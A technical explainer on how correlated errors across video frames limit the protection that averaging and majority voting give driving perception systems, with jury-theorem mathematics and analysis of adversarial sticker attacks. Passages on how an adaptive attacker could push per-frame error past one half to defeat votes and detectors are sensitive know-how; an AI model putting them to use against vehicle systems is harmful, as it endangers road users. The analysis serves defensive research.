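# Correlated errors across video frames and the limits of averaging and voting against an adversary

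## How perception systems combine frames, and why this is thought to protect them

Correlated errors across video frames are mistakes that a vision model makes on several pictures of the same object because the pictures share whatever caused the mistake. Most research on them concerns cars. A driving camera commonly takes 20 to 30 still images, or frames, every second, so a car approaching a stop sign collects dozens of pictures of it. Each picture seems to give the model another chance to read the sign correctly. If the model misreads a few frames, whether on its own or because of a vandal's sticker, the correct readings from the other frames should outvote the errors.

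Combining frames helps with errors that occur independently in each frame, as random sensor noise mostly does. It helps much less with errors that persist across frames, such as those caused by a low sun, a branch across a sign, or a sticker that fools the model from every distance.

### One stop sign, from camera to brake

If a camera system can detect a stop sign from 25 metres away, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 1.8 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 54 frames on the way. One approach by one camera to one object is an encounter. The system cannot wait for all 54 frames, because the car needs room to brake. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a paper on attacking object detectors, cites a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 50 km/h the car needs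 about 14 metres. That leaves 11 metres, or roughly 24 frames, in which to decide.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, divides the software behind the camera into perception, planning and control. Perception starts with a detector, a neural network that searches an image for objects. For each object, it outputs a box, a class label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The system discards detections whose score falls below a threshold. A basic detector processes each frame without using the previous one. Its per-frame error rate is the share of frames on which its output is wrong.

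Next, the tracker links detections across frames into one object with a position and a velocity. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that only detections that stay consistent over several frames get through the tracker and influence the driving. The planner then selects a braking action, and the controller applies the brakes. Khan and colleagues stress that each stage relies on the output of the stage before it, so if perception loses a sign, the planner never brakes for it.

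Many cars on sale use a shorter version of the chain, in which the software recognises a sign and shows its symbol to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use windscreen cameras for this purpose.

### Where the frames come together

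Engineers can merge frames at six places along this chain, and one system may use several of them.

- Pixels. The network takes several consecutive images as a single input. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a traffic light recogniser of this kind that runs at more than 25 frames a second on a small embedded chip.
- Learned features. Inside a network each image turns into arrays of numbers that encode edges, shapes and parts, and the system merges the arrays of neighbouring frames before it outputs any object. *Flow-Guided Feature Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (2017) took this route when nearly all rival methods still combined only the finished boxes.
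- Scores. The system links overlapping boxes from frame to frame and replaces their separate confidence scores with the average or the maximum. A method called Seq-NMS, which *Sequence Level Semantics Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (2019) summarises, does exactly this.
- Votes. Multi-frame voting accepts an output only if enough of the last n frames agree. MathWorks' *Multi-Object Tracker*, part of a commercial toolbox for driving software, offers three detections in five updates as its example. Radar trackers use the same rule, and radartutorial.eu's *Radar Basics* gives the same three of five as typical.
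- Tracks. The tracker predicts where an object should be in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the new detection, so every estimate carries traces of earlier frames. Autoware's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design*, which documents an open-source driving system, adds an interpolator that fills in from the tracks when the detector's output drops out.
- Memory. The system stores a past result and falls back on it. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, the manual for version 2.0 of an open driving platform, describes a module that keeps outputting the last certain colour of a light while the current reading is unclear. Wang and colleagues found a stronger form in commercial cars, which they call spatial memorization: the car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. A tracker typically forgets within three seconds.

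Temporal averaging takes the mean of several frames' pixels, features or scores. In video research, merging has moved from the end of the processing chain towards the middle. *Beyond Boxes* (2024) describes early methods that corrected finished bounding boxes, later methods that merged the features of whole frames, and more recent ones that merge the features of individual candidate objects. Many driving systems first project the features onto a top-down map of the ground, then merge the maps over time. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists eleven such methods.

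Perception systems combine frames to cope with accidental degradation, such as blur or a blocked view. *Practical Video Object Detection via Feature Selection and Aggregation* (2024) gives the standard reason, which is that other frames can supply what a degraded frame lacks. According to *OnlineBEV* (2025), the gain from merging is limited when the number of frames is large, even after the software corrects for the car's own motion. The method in that paper addresses this by aligning old features with new ones. Poor alignment may well explain part of the limit, but the gain would also level off if the frames mostly repeated one another.

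### Perturbations, stickers and posters

After researchers showed how easily a chosen input can mislead a neural network, people extended the argument that combining frames protects against random errors to cover deliberate attacks. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, or to an object in view, chosen to make a model err. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives the usual formulation. The attacker starts from a clean image x and searches for an altered image, within a distance ε of x, that the model gets wrong. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker aims for a particular one.

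The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here y is the true label and J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, which training tries to minimise. The gradient ∇J is positive at pixels where a brighter value would raise the loss and negative where a darker value would. The sign function keeps only the direction, so nearly every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε. One such change has almost no effect, but many thousands that all raise the loss can change the predicted label while a person still recognises an ordinary stop sign. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times with a smaller ε.

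The formula alters a digital file. To use it on a moving car, an attacker would need access to the images between the camera and the network, but could then add a new perturbation to every frame. A physical attack alters the object itself. Wang and colleagues name two common forms, sticker patches on a real sign and printed posters that replace or imitate the whole sign. Both are cheap, and neither requires access to the car, but the attacker loses control over the pixels. The printer shifts the colours, the sun changes the contrast, and the pattern grows from a few pixels to hundreds as the car approaches. Yan and Yin mark only two of the 50 methods in their table of classical attacks as physical, but they compiled the table as a list of digital attacks, so this count is weak evidence of how rare physical ones are.

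In a 54-frame encounter, a digital attacker can choose a different perturbation for each frame. A physical attacker has to choose one and cannot change it between frames, but it is present in every frame in which the camera has a clear view of the sign.

A hiding attack stops an object detector from reporting a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there. Zhao and colleagues explain that to hide a stop sign, the perturbation has to push either the confidence that a bounding box holds an object or the probability of the class "stop sign" below the threshold for reporting a detection. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction, and one that detects a false sign may brake with traffic close behind.

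### The protective argument

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, made the best-known case that a moving camera defeats adversarial attacks. They printed perturbed stop signs, fixed them to a real one, and drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They reasoned that an attack might work at a certain distance, but the car would still recognise the sign from other distances, so "a simple rolling majority voting algorithm over the frames" would correct the error.

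Spelled out in full, and in a more general form than Lu and colleagues gave it, the argument has three premises:

1. The model is right on most frames.
2. Its errors in different frames are independent, which means that knowing one frame failed tells nothing about whether another did.
3. An attacker cannot change premise 1 or premise 2.

Therefore enough frames make the combined error as small as one likes.

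Given the premises, the conclusion follows from a classical theorem on majority votes, and the error shrinks quickly. If a model errs independently on 10% of frames, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Each premise had some evidence behind it. The road test supports the claim that the model is mostly right. *Rogue Signs* (2018), a paper on fooling sign recognition with doctored logos, supports independence. It reports that when a recogniser mistakes a round object for a traffic sign by chance, the label changes from frame to frame as the background and viewing angle change, so a system can ignore detections whose label keeps changing. Evidence for the attacker's limits comes from Lu and colleagues, who photographed printed signs from two distances. The detector found signs with one kind of perturbation only 45% as often as clean signs at half a metre,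 but 96% as often at 1.5 metres.

Errors in different frames are not independent even without an attacker. In the same paper, the detector found the stop sign in only 30% of the unaltered photographs that Lu and colleagues took from a car. They blamed distance for many of the misses and also suspected poor light. With unaltered printed signs, the detection rate fell from 65% at half a metre to 28% at 1.5 metres. Distance and light are common causes, meaning conditions that many or all frames of an encounter share and that make them fail together. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves only 46 centimetres between frames, so if the detector misses a sign because it is too far away, it will very probably miss it in the next frame as well.

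Even the sports ball fits this pattern. The webcam recorded two frames a second, so if the two bad frames were neighbours and the error persisted between them, it lasted at least half a second. A camera at 30 frames a second would then have produced about 15 wrong frames in a row, enough to win any three-of-five vote.

Some software combines readings in a way that assumes their errors are independent. A traffic light module in Autoware combines readings from several cameras by converting each confidence p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and adding up the results for each colour. In the documentation's example, two cameras report green with confidences of 0.95 and 0.94 and a third reports red with 0.95, so green wins by 5.7 to 2.9. Adding log-odds is correct only if the cameras err independently once the true colour is fixed. If one patch of glare caused both green readings, the sum would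 count a single mistake twice. Successive frames from one camera have far more in common than images from two different cameras.

The third premise is the one an attacker targets. Lu and colleagues remarked that "detector errors are quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent" in repeated photographs of the same scene. They meant this as a way to tell the two apart, but a vote cannot remove consistent errors. Their case therefore depended on the scene changing as the car moves, and they acknowledged that this argument might not hold for long. They asked whether anyone could build a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions, and their own results gave some reason to think so. One attack on a sign classifier cut recognition to 70% of the clean rate from half a metre and to 23% from 1.5 metres. Its coarser pattern survived distance better, which suggests that an attacker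 could combine coarse and fine patterns on one sign.

A year later, Zhao and colleagues wrote that a practical attack on a detector must work on "most, if not all, of the frames", and they aimed to design one that did. An attacker who optimises against a known defence in this way is called adaptive. Success would weaken the argument that combining frames protects the system, because one sticker can both raise the per-frame error rate and make the errors coincide.

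The protection from combining frames depends on how many of them the attack affects. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) measured how far an attack shifted the internal features of a model that merges frames. The shift was 0.16 when the attack affected only the latest frame and 0.22, measured at the same point, when it affected every frame. Clean earlier frames therefore reduced the shift by about a quarter, but a sticker on a sign appears whenever the sign does, so no earlier frame shows the sign clean. Tracking has a similar limit. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that it makes a driving system harder to attack but leaves it open to perturbations that fool the detector reliably. If a sticker makes the model wrong on more than half of the frames, majority voting helps the attacker, because each further frame is more likely to confirm the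 error than to correct it.

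## What independence buys, and what correlation takes away

The theorem behind majority voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet asked how often a majority of jurors would be right if each had the same probability of reaching the right verdict and erred independently of the others. In video, the frames of one encounter correspond to the jurors, and the model's output on each frame is a vote that counts as right or wrong.

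If independent votes are each right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of votes grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. If each vote is right less than half the time, that probability falls towards 0. Both statements assume an odd number of votes, so that there are no ties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares independent votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share that are correct settles near the coin's bias, so a bias even slightly above one half almost certainly gives a correct majority in a long series.

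For a per-frame error rate q, the chance that a majority of n independent frames is wrong is

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k frames are wrong. Suppose a model misreads stop signs on 20% of frames. A vote over three frames is wrong 10.4% of the time, over five frames 5.8%, and over eleven frames 1.2%. With 31 frames, about one second of video, the majority errs once in about 11,000 encounters.

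### How many frames the frames are worth

That figure holds only if the frames' errors are independent. To see what correlation does to it, let Xᵢ be 1 if frame i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of the Xᵢ is the share of wrong frames, and the vote fails when this share exceeds one half. The variance of each Xᵢ, which measures how widely it scatters around its mean, is σ² = q(1 − q), or 0.16 for the 20% model.

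Suppose that any two frames of an encounter have the same error correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. There are n variances of σ² each and, counting each pair in both orders, n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Averaging divides the sum by n, and therefore its variance by n²:

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

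The same expression can be rearranged as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so averaging more frames can't reduce the variance below ρσ².

An average of m independent frames would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of frames:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Thirty frames are equivalent to 7.7 independent ones if their correlation ρ is 0.1, 1.9 if it is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9. The effective number stays below 1/ρ however large n becomes, so at a correlation of 0.5 even an endless video is equivalent to fewer than two independent frames. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the same point about electorates, where adding voters achieves little once their votes are highly correlated.

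A constant correlation is a crude assumption, because frames a second apart have less in common than neighbours do. A more realistic model lets the correlation fade. If neighbouring frames have correlation r, frames two apart have r², and frames k apart have rᵏ. There are n − k pairs at distance k, so adding up the covariances gives

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) rᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1

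The effective number of frames is now n divided by the term in square brackets. With r = 0.9 and n = 30, that term is 13.3, so the thirty frames are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. The car in the earlier stop sign example had roughly 24 frames to decide, which with the same r would be equivalent to about 2.0.

When correlation fades with the time between frames, the error of the average has no floor, since the effective number of frames keeps growing and approaches n(1 − r)/(1 + r), or one independent frame for every 19 recorded. Recording for longer helps, but a faster camera adds almost nothing. Two seconds of video at 30 frames a second are worth 3.7 independent frames. One second at 60 frames a second contains just as many frames, but they are closer together in time, so the correlation between neighbours rises to about 0.95 and the effective number stays at 2.3, the same as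 for one second at 30 frames a second.

The value of 0.9 is an illustration, but it is close to what some researchers assume. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated how much test data it would take to prove that automated cars drive more safely than people. They supposed, from judgement rather than measurement, that frames are probably highly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. At 50 km/h a car covers ten metres in about 22 frames, over which a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames would fall to about 0.1 (0.9²²). On their assumption, a 25-metre approach to a sign gives the car two or three separate looks at it.

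Correlation does the most damage when errors are rare. The chance that two given frames are both wrong is

P(both wrong) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Gottschalk and colleagues use this formula for two perception networks that back each other up. If each fails once in a million times and they fail independently, both fail together once in a trillion. A correlation of just 0.01 raises that to about once in a hundred million, ten thousand times as often. When they trained pairs of simple networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, the correlation between the two networks' errors was between 0.57 and 0.74. Using separate training data for each network lowered it the most. These figures are for different networks given the same image, so they do not carry over directly to one network applied to many frames. But they show how strongly a difficult image can correlate errors, and frames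 of one encounter usually share both the network and most of the image.

### One bad encounter in eight

Suppose the 20% model does not err at the same rate everywhere. In seven encounters out of eight the conditions are good and it misreads 10% of frames. In the eighth, a common cause such as glare or a sticker is present throughout, and it misreads 90%. Within each encounter, the remaining errors are independent. The per-frame error rate is the same as before:

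(7/8 × 10%) + (1/8 × 90%) = 20%

A test that pools all frames would not distinguish this model from the one with fully independent errors, yet their votes behave very differently.

| Frames in the vote | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one bad encounter in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| 31 | 0.009% | 12.5% |

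Adding frames beyond the eleventh barely improves the majority vote, because by then it is almost always right in the good encounters and almost always wrong in the bad ones. At 31 frames, the majority is wrong about 1,400 times as often as it would be if the errors were independent.

The correlation between two frames of an encounter equals the variance of the error rate across encounters divided by q(1 − q). Here that is 0.07/0.16, or about 0.44, which makes 31 frames equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The probability that two frames are both wrong is 11%, instead of the 4% expected under independence. So if one frame is wrong, the next is wrong with a probability of 55%.

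The limit of 12.5% follows from a general rule. Let Q be the error rate within a particular encounter, which varies from one encounter to the next. If the frames err independently once Q is fixed, the law of large numbers applies inside each encounter, and the share of wrong frames settles at Q. A long vote therefore fails in every encounter where Q is above one half and succeeds in every one where it is below. If Q is exactly one half, the outcome is a coin toss. As the number of frames grows,

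P(majority wrong) → P(Q > ½) + ½ · P(Q = ½)

Leaving aside exact ties, as the number of frames per encounter grows, the vote's error rate approaches the share of encounters whose per-frame error rate exceeds one half. The average error rate over all frames does not appear in this limit.

Jury theory has the same result for jurors who share their evidence. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, so that every juror reasons from the same misleading clue. Adding jurors makes it more certain that the majority interprets the evidence as well as anyone could, but it doesn't improve the evidence. They proved that the majority's accuracy therefore converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The example above is a case of their model. The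 evidence misleads in one encounter out of eight, and each frame follows the evidence nine times out of ten.

Dietrich and List remark that in earlier models of dependent votes, the majority usually still approached certainty of being right, as in Condorcet's theorem, but more slowly. Correlation between video frames has this effect when it fades as the car approaches. The vote then needs more time, which a car nearing a junction may not have. Video also contains conditions that last for the whole encounter. These change the answer the vote settles on, so more time does not help.

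The protective argument assumes that the model is right on most frames and that its errors are independent, but these premises conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same tension for juries. Votes are independent only when everything the voters share, such as the evidence or the heat in the room, is held fixed, and under some of those fixed conditions most voters are wrong. For a camera, it is plausible that the model is right on most frames when averaged over all encounters, but frames are not independent across encounters as a whole. Independence is more plausible within a single encounter, where the model may be wrong on most frames.

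Voting still reduced the error in the example from 20% to 12.5%. According to the encyclopedia, more votes never hurt if, for any margin, accuracy is above one half by that margin at least as often as it is below one half by it. The example meets this condition because 90% accuracy is seven times as common as 10%. A model can fail the condition and still be right on most frames. For example, a model that errs on 60% of frames in four out of ten encounters, and on none in the other six, has a per-frame error rate of 24%. But a vote over 31 frames is wrong in 35% of encounters, and a vote over very many frames is wrong in 40%.

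Shared causes also make agreement between frames weaker evidence than it seems. If each frame has a 20% chance of error and the errors are independent, all 31 frames will be wrong together in about two of every 10²² encounters. If one encounter in eight is bad, this happens in about one of every 210. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) found a similar effect in simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together on about five questions in 100 million. In the simulation, each adviser's answer depended on a hidden score that combined a shared random part with a private one. When these scores had a correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000, and at 0.5, on about one in 67.

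### Why the correlation alone does not settle it

Engineers cannot work out how reliable a vote is by measuring ρ, as two further models show. Both misread 20% of frames and have an error correlation of 0.25.

One model misreads 40% of frames in half of all encounters and none in the other half. Because the error rate is below one half in every encounter, a majority vote over enough frames will almost always be right. The vote is wrong in 6.4% of encounters when each has 31 frames, and in about 1% when each has 101.

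The other model's errors are concentrated in one encounter out of five, where it misreads 60% of frames. In the rest it misreads 10%. A majority vote over 31 frames is wrong in 17.4% of encounters, and with more frames this rises towards 20%, which is the error rate of a single frame.

The concentrated model is a version of Boland, Proschan and Tong's 1989 model, in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. For a camera, the leader is the verdict that the shared conditions favour. Suppose that verdict is wrong in 20% of encounters, and each frame follows it half the time and otherwise errs on its own at a rate of 20%. When the shared verdict is wrong, the probability that a frame is wrong is 50% + (50% × 20%) = 60%. When the shared verdict is right, the probability is 50% × 20% = 10%. Two frames are correlated only if both follow the leader, which happens with probability ½ × ½, so ρ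 is 0.25. Karge (2026) derives conversions like this between the opinion-leader model and ordinary covariance and correlation in *Bridging Dependence*.

This model has a sharp threshold. If frames follow the shared verdict less than 37.5% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.14, the independent readings eventually outvote a wrong shared verdict and the long-run error is zero. Above that threshold, the majority eventually matches the shared verdict, right or wrong, and the long-run error jumps to 20%.

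What the correlation does provide is a guarantee against the worst case. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate a bound that Ladha proved in 1992:

P(majority right) ≥ d² / (s² + d²)

Here s² is the variance of the number of right votes, and d is the expected number of right votes minus n/2. For a per-frame error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.25, the bound approaches 69% as the number of frames grows. The long-run error of a vote can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 31%, depending on how the errors are distributed over encounters. Arrhenius and Markström point out that the bound is sometimes far too pessimistic, because it accounts only for correlations between pairs of votes, not for how larger groups fail together.

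Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, showed the same gap by filling in the missing information in two ways. In the first, positive correlation makes the majority less accurate, and enlarging the jury can reduce accuracy further until the jury passes a certain size. In the second, correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. The first result covers only weak dependence, because its construction allows a correlation of at most about 0.07 for 31 votes, so it describes neighbouring frames poorly. Even for those frames, though, knowing whether voting will help requires the error rate of each encounter, which cannot be replaced by an average over frames or a correlation between pairs.

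### What an attacker has to achieve

To defeat a majority vote, an attacker only needs to push the per-frame error rate above one half. Suppose a sticker raises the error rate on one stop sign from 20% to 60%, and the frames otherwise err independently. A system that relied on a single frame would still read the sign correctly 40% of the time, but a vote over 31 frames would be wrong in about 87% of encounters, and a vote over 101 frames in about 98%.

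The vote's error rate rises steeply around the tipping point. At a per-frame error rate of 45%, a vote over 31 frames is wrong 29% of the time, and at 55% it is wrong 71% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström give the slope at one half as roughly √(2n/π), which increases with the number of frames n and is 4.4 for 31 frames. Near one half, each percentage point an attacker adds to the per-frame error rate therefore adds more than four points to the vote's error rate.

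An attacker can do better than independent errors. If exactly 16 of the 31 frames are wrong in every encounter, the vote always fails, although the per-frame error rate is only 52%. Arrhenius and Markström describe the opposite case, a jury that never errs because a bare majority is right every time. A digital attacker who can alter individual frames could target 16 and leave the other 15 alone. A physical attacker cannot control the number of wrong frames so exactly, so the sticker has to work often enough to keep the per-frame error rate safely above one half.

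Such an attack would be hard to detect from average error rates. If one stop sign in a hundred carries the sticker, the per-frame error rate over all signs rises only from 20% to 20.4%, even though the vote fails in 87% of encounters with an altered sign.

### A defence that assumes independence

VisionGuard*, a defence published by Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, is a practical test of the theorem. It takes a vote on whether a traffic sign carries adversarial stickers and leaves reading the sign to a separate classifier.

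VisionGuard* extends VisionGuard, an earlier detector that checks one frame at a time. The classifier outputs a probability for every type of sign, first for the frame and then for a copy with altered brightness. Changing the brightness should make little difference to a clean sign, but it tends to disrupt the effect of a sticker. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, VisionGuard labels the frame "adversarial". VisionGuard* outputs "adversarial" if at least half of the most recent frames have that label.

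Proposition III.2 in the paper gives three conditions under which the vote is more accurate than the single-frame detector:

1. The detector's outputs on the different frames are independent.
2. Its accuracy p on a single frame is above one half.
3. The number of frames L satisfies L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)².

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent votes can stray from its expected value. The expected number of right outputs among L frames is Lp. For the vote to fail, the actual number has to fall below L/2, which means that it misses the expected value by more than L(2p − 1)/2. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a miss that large is at most

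2 · exp(−L(2p − 1)² / 2)

The vote beats the single-frame detector if this is smaller than 1 − p, the error rate of a single frame. Solving for L gives condition 3.

At an accuracy of 60% the formula yields about 80 frames, and at 90% it yields 9.4. The caption of the paper's graph gives 40.24 and 4.69, half the correct values. Both sets of figures are higher than necessary, because the bound is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. If errors are independent, a vote over three frames is already more accurate than a single frame, raising accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, or from 90% to 97.2%. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose. For 31 frames at 80% accuracy, it bounds the vote's error at 0.75%, more than 80 times the true value.

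The independence condition matters far more than the exact number of frames. Kaur and colleagues state the condition but don't test it, and their experiment gives reason to doubt that it holds. They filmed clean and stickered stop, yield and speed limit signs in daylight with a smartphone at 30 frames a second, and report five videos for each type of sign. The videos lasted 12 seconds on average and began about 15 metres from the sign. Even if the camera went all the way to the sign, it moved only about 4 centimetres between frames, whereas a car at 50 km/h would move about 46 centimetres.

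They also applied the same vote to two other single-frame detectors. One measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. The other filters out noise and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The table shows some of the results, and its last column applies the binomial formula to each single-frame accuracy.

| Detector and sign | One frame | Vote over 30 frames | Vote over all past frames | 30 frames if independent |
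|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, stickered yield sign | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% | over 99.9% |
| Brightness, stickered stop sign, other classifier | 77.2% | 88.7% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| Feature distance, clean speed limit sign | 72% | 93.8% | 99.2% | 99% |
| Feature distance, clean yield sign | 61.8% | 54.6% | 60% | 87% |
| Feature distance, stickered yield sign | 34% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5% |
| Noise filter, stickered speed limit sign | 34% | 26.6% | 11.2% | 5% |

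Voting helped in most cases. With the brightness detector, a vote over all past frames was more accurate than a single frame in seven of the eight combinations of sign and classifier Kaur and colleagues tried. But the gains at 30 frames were often much smaller than they would be if the frames were independent. For the stickered yield sign, the formula predicts less than one error in a million, but the vote was wrong about 10% of the time. Detectors that were right less than half the time on a single frame mostly stayed below half or got worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts, though more slowly than they would with independent frames.

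Some of the figures in the table are close to simple fractions. The clean yield sign would score 60% if the vote settled on the right answer in three of five videos and on the wrong one in the other two. The averages for stickered yield signs fit six videos better than the five mentioned in the text. With six videos, 83.3% would mean five were right, and 33.3% would mean two were. This is a reconstruction, because the paper reports only averages, not results for single videos. But it fits the pattern that the general limit predicts, in which a long vote is right in every encounter whose own error rate is below one half and wrong in the others.

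Kaur and colleagues explain the feature-distance detector's yield sign results differently. They write that the accuracy figures may be imprecise because they come from only a few tens of frames, and that the proposition does not promise steady improvement. Both points may be true, but neither explains why a vote over 30 frames does worse than a single frame when the formula puts the vote's accuracy at 87%. Correlated errors among frames of the same video would explain it.

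The sign classifier did far worse than any of the detectors. With the stickers in place, it correctly labeled 1.6% of stop sign frames, 0.5% of speed limit sign frames and 22.3% of yield sign frames. A majority vote across frames would not have corrected these errors. Even for the yield sign, 31 independent frames would produce a correct majority only about once in 3,000 encounters. Picking the most common label could do better if the wrong answers were scattered over many types of sign, but whoever designs such stickers aims for one particular wrong label.

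VisionGuard* could do better than this because its detector was right on most frames of the stickered signs. Kaur and colleagues had set the detector's threshold using signs with the same kind of stickers, and they had not designed the stickers to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker would try to push the detector's error rate past one half as well. If this worked, the vote would report the altered sign as clean.

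## Why frames taken within a second fail together

An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car moves 46 centimetres between frames, so a stop sign 40 metres ahead looks only about 1.2% larger in the next frame. If the sign is 75 centimetres wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign's image widens from 18.8 to 19.0 pixels. After one second, the car is 26 metres from the sign and the image is 28.7 pixels wide, about 50% wider than in the first frame.

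The view changes faster as the car gets closer to the sign, so the views that differ most come in the last second, when it is too late to stop. At 10 metres, each new frame enlarges the sign by nearly 5%. The car has to decide earlier, between 25 and 14 metres from the sign, and over those 24 or so frames the sign's width grows by about 80%.

### What the frames share, and for how long

Consecutive frames also share everything else that stays the same while the camera takes them.

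| Source | Examples | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Surface of the object | Faded paint, dirt, a sticker | Every encounter, until someone cleans or replaces the sign |
| Scene | Passing lorry, oncoming headlights | A fraction of a second to a few seconds |
| Scene | Low sun, rain, a branch across the sign | Often the whole encounter |
| Sensor | Random pixel noise | One frame |
| Sensor | Wrong exposure, motion blur | Several frames |
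| Sensor | Dirt or water on the lens | Many encounters, until it dries or someone wipes it off |
| Model's weights | A type of sign that was rare in training | Every encounter, until a software update |

Only random pixel noise is independent from frame to frame. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026), a study of traffic sign recognition on video from Indian roads, lists motion blur, partial occlusion and sudden changes of light among the causes of unstable output. Even a brief disturbance of this kind can affect many frames. At 30 frames per second, headlights that dazzle the camera for half a second spoil 15 frames. Compression also links frames, because video formats store many of them as changes to neighbouring ones and so carry image content from one frame into the next.

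An error often needs several of these causes at once. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a car that a laser-based detector missed for three scans in a row. They attribute the misses to the car's distance combined with its black paint, which absorbs laser light. Such an error ends as soon as any one of the causes it needs is gone. If a model misreads a faded sign only in low sun, it reads the sign correctly once a cloud covers the sun, even though the sign's paint and the model's weights haven't changed.

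Safety engineers have to allow for correlated errors when they calculate the risk of a long failure from the error rate on single frames. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe enough, uses a formula to connect that risk to the error rate. The formula can differ between driving conditions, because rain or snow, for example, can change how single-frame errors combine into sequences.

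### Similar frames can still get different outputs

Neighbouring frames can look alike without producing the same errors, because a small change in the image can move a score across the threshold for reporting a detection. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If a sign's score drifts between 0.45 and 0.55, the detector reports the sign in some frames and misses it in others. If the score stays near 0.1, the detector misses the sign in every frame. The frames may be equally similar in both cases.

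The first pattern is usually called flicker. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines a narrow form of it, in which the detector's score for an object is at least 0.5 in the frames before and after, but in the frame between them is below 0.6 and at most 90% of the score just before. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, retains a confirmed object through at most two misses in a row. That covers flicker, but not an object that stays below the threshold for half a second.

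### Sets of frames that look the same

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues made the most careful measurement of flicker. They took 3,139 everyday videos from the ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB collections, picked one random frame (the anchor) from each, and added up to ten frames on either side, all within about 0.3 seconds of the anchor. Four trained annotators compared 71,660 pairs of anchors and neighbouring frames and discarded those in which the object, the background or the blur had changed noticeably. About 81% of the pairs remained, leaving a median of 20 similar frames per anchor.

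Shankar and colleagues then compared ordinary accuracy, the share of anchors that a classifier labels correctly, with worst-frame accuracy, which counts a set as correct only if the classifier is right on every frame in it. All 45 classifiers they tested had lower worst-frame accuracy, with a median loss of 16 percentage points on the ImageNet-Vid sets and 10 on the YouTube-BB sets. ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 67.5% to 52.5%. The best classifier in the 2019 study, a larger network with extra training on video frames, fell from 84.8% to 70.2%.

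Object detectors' results also varied from frame to frame. Their usual score, mean average precision, reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. When Shankar and colleagues replaced each anchor frame with the neighbouring frame on which the detector did worst, the scores of three detectors fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points. The scores still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points when class labels were ignored, so the detectors were also misplacing or missing objects.

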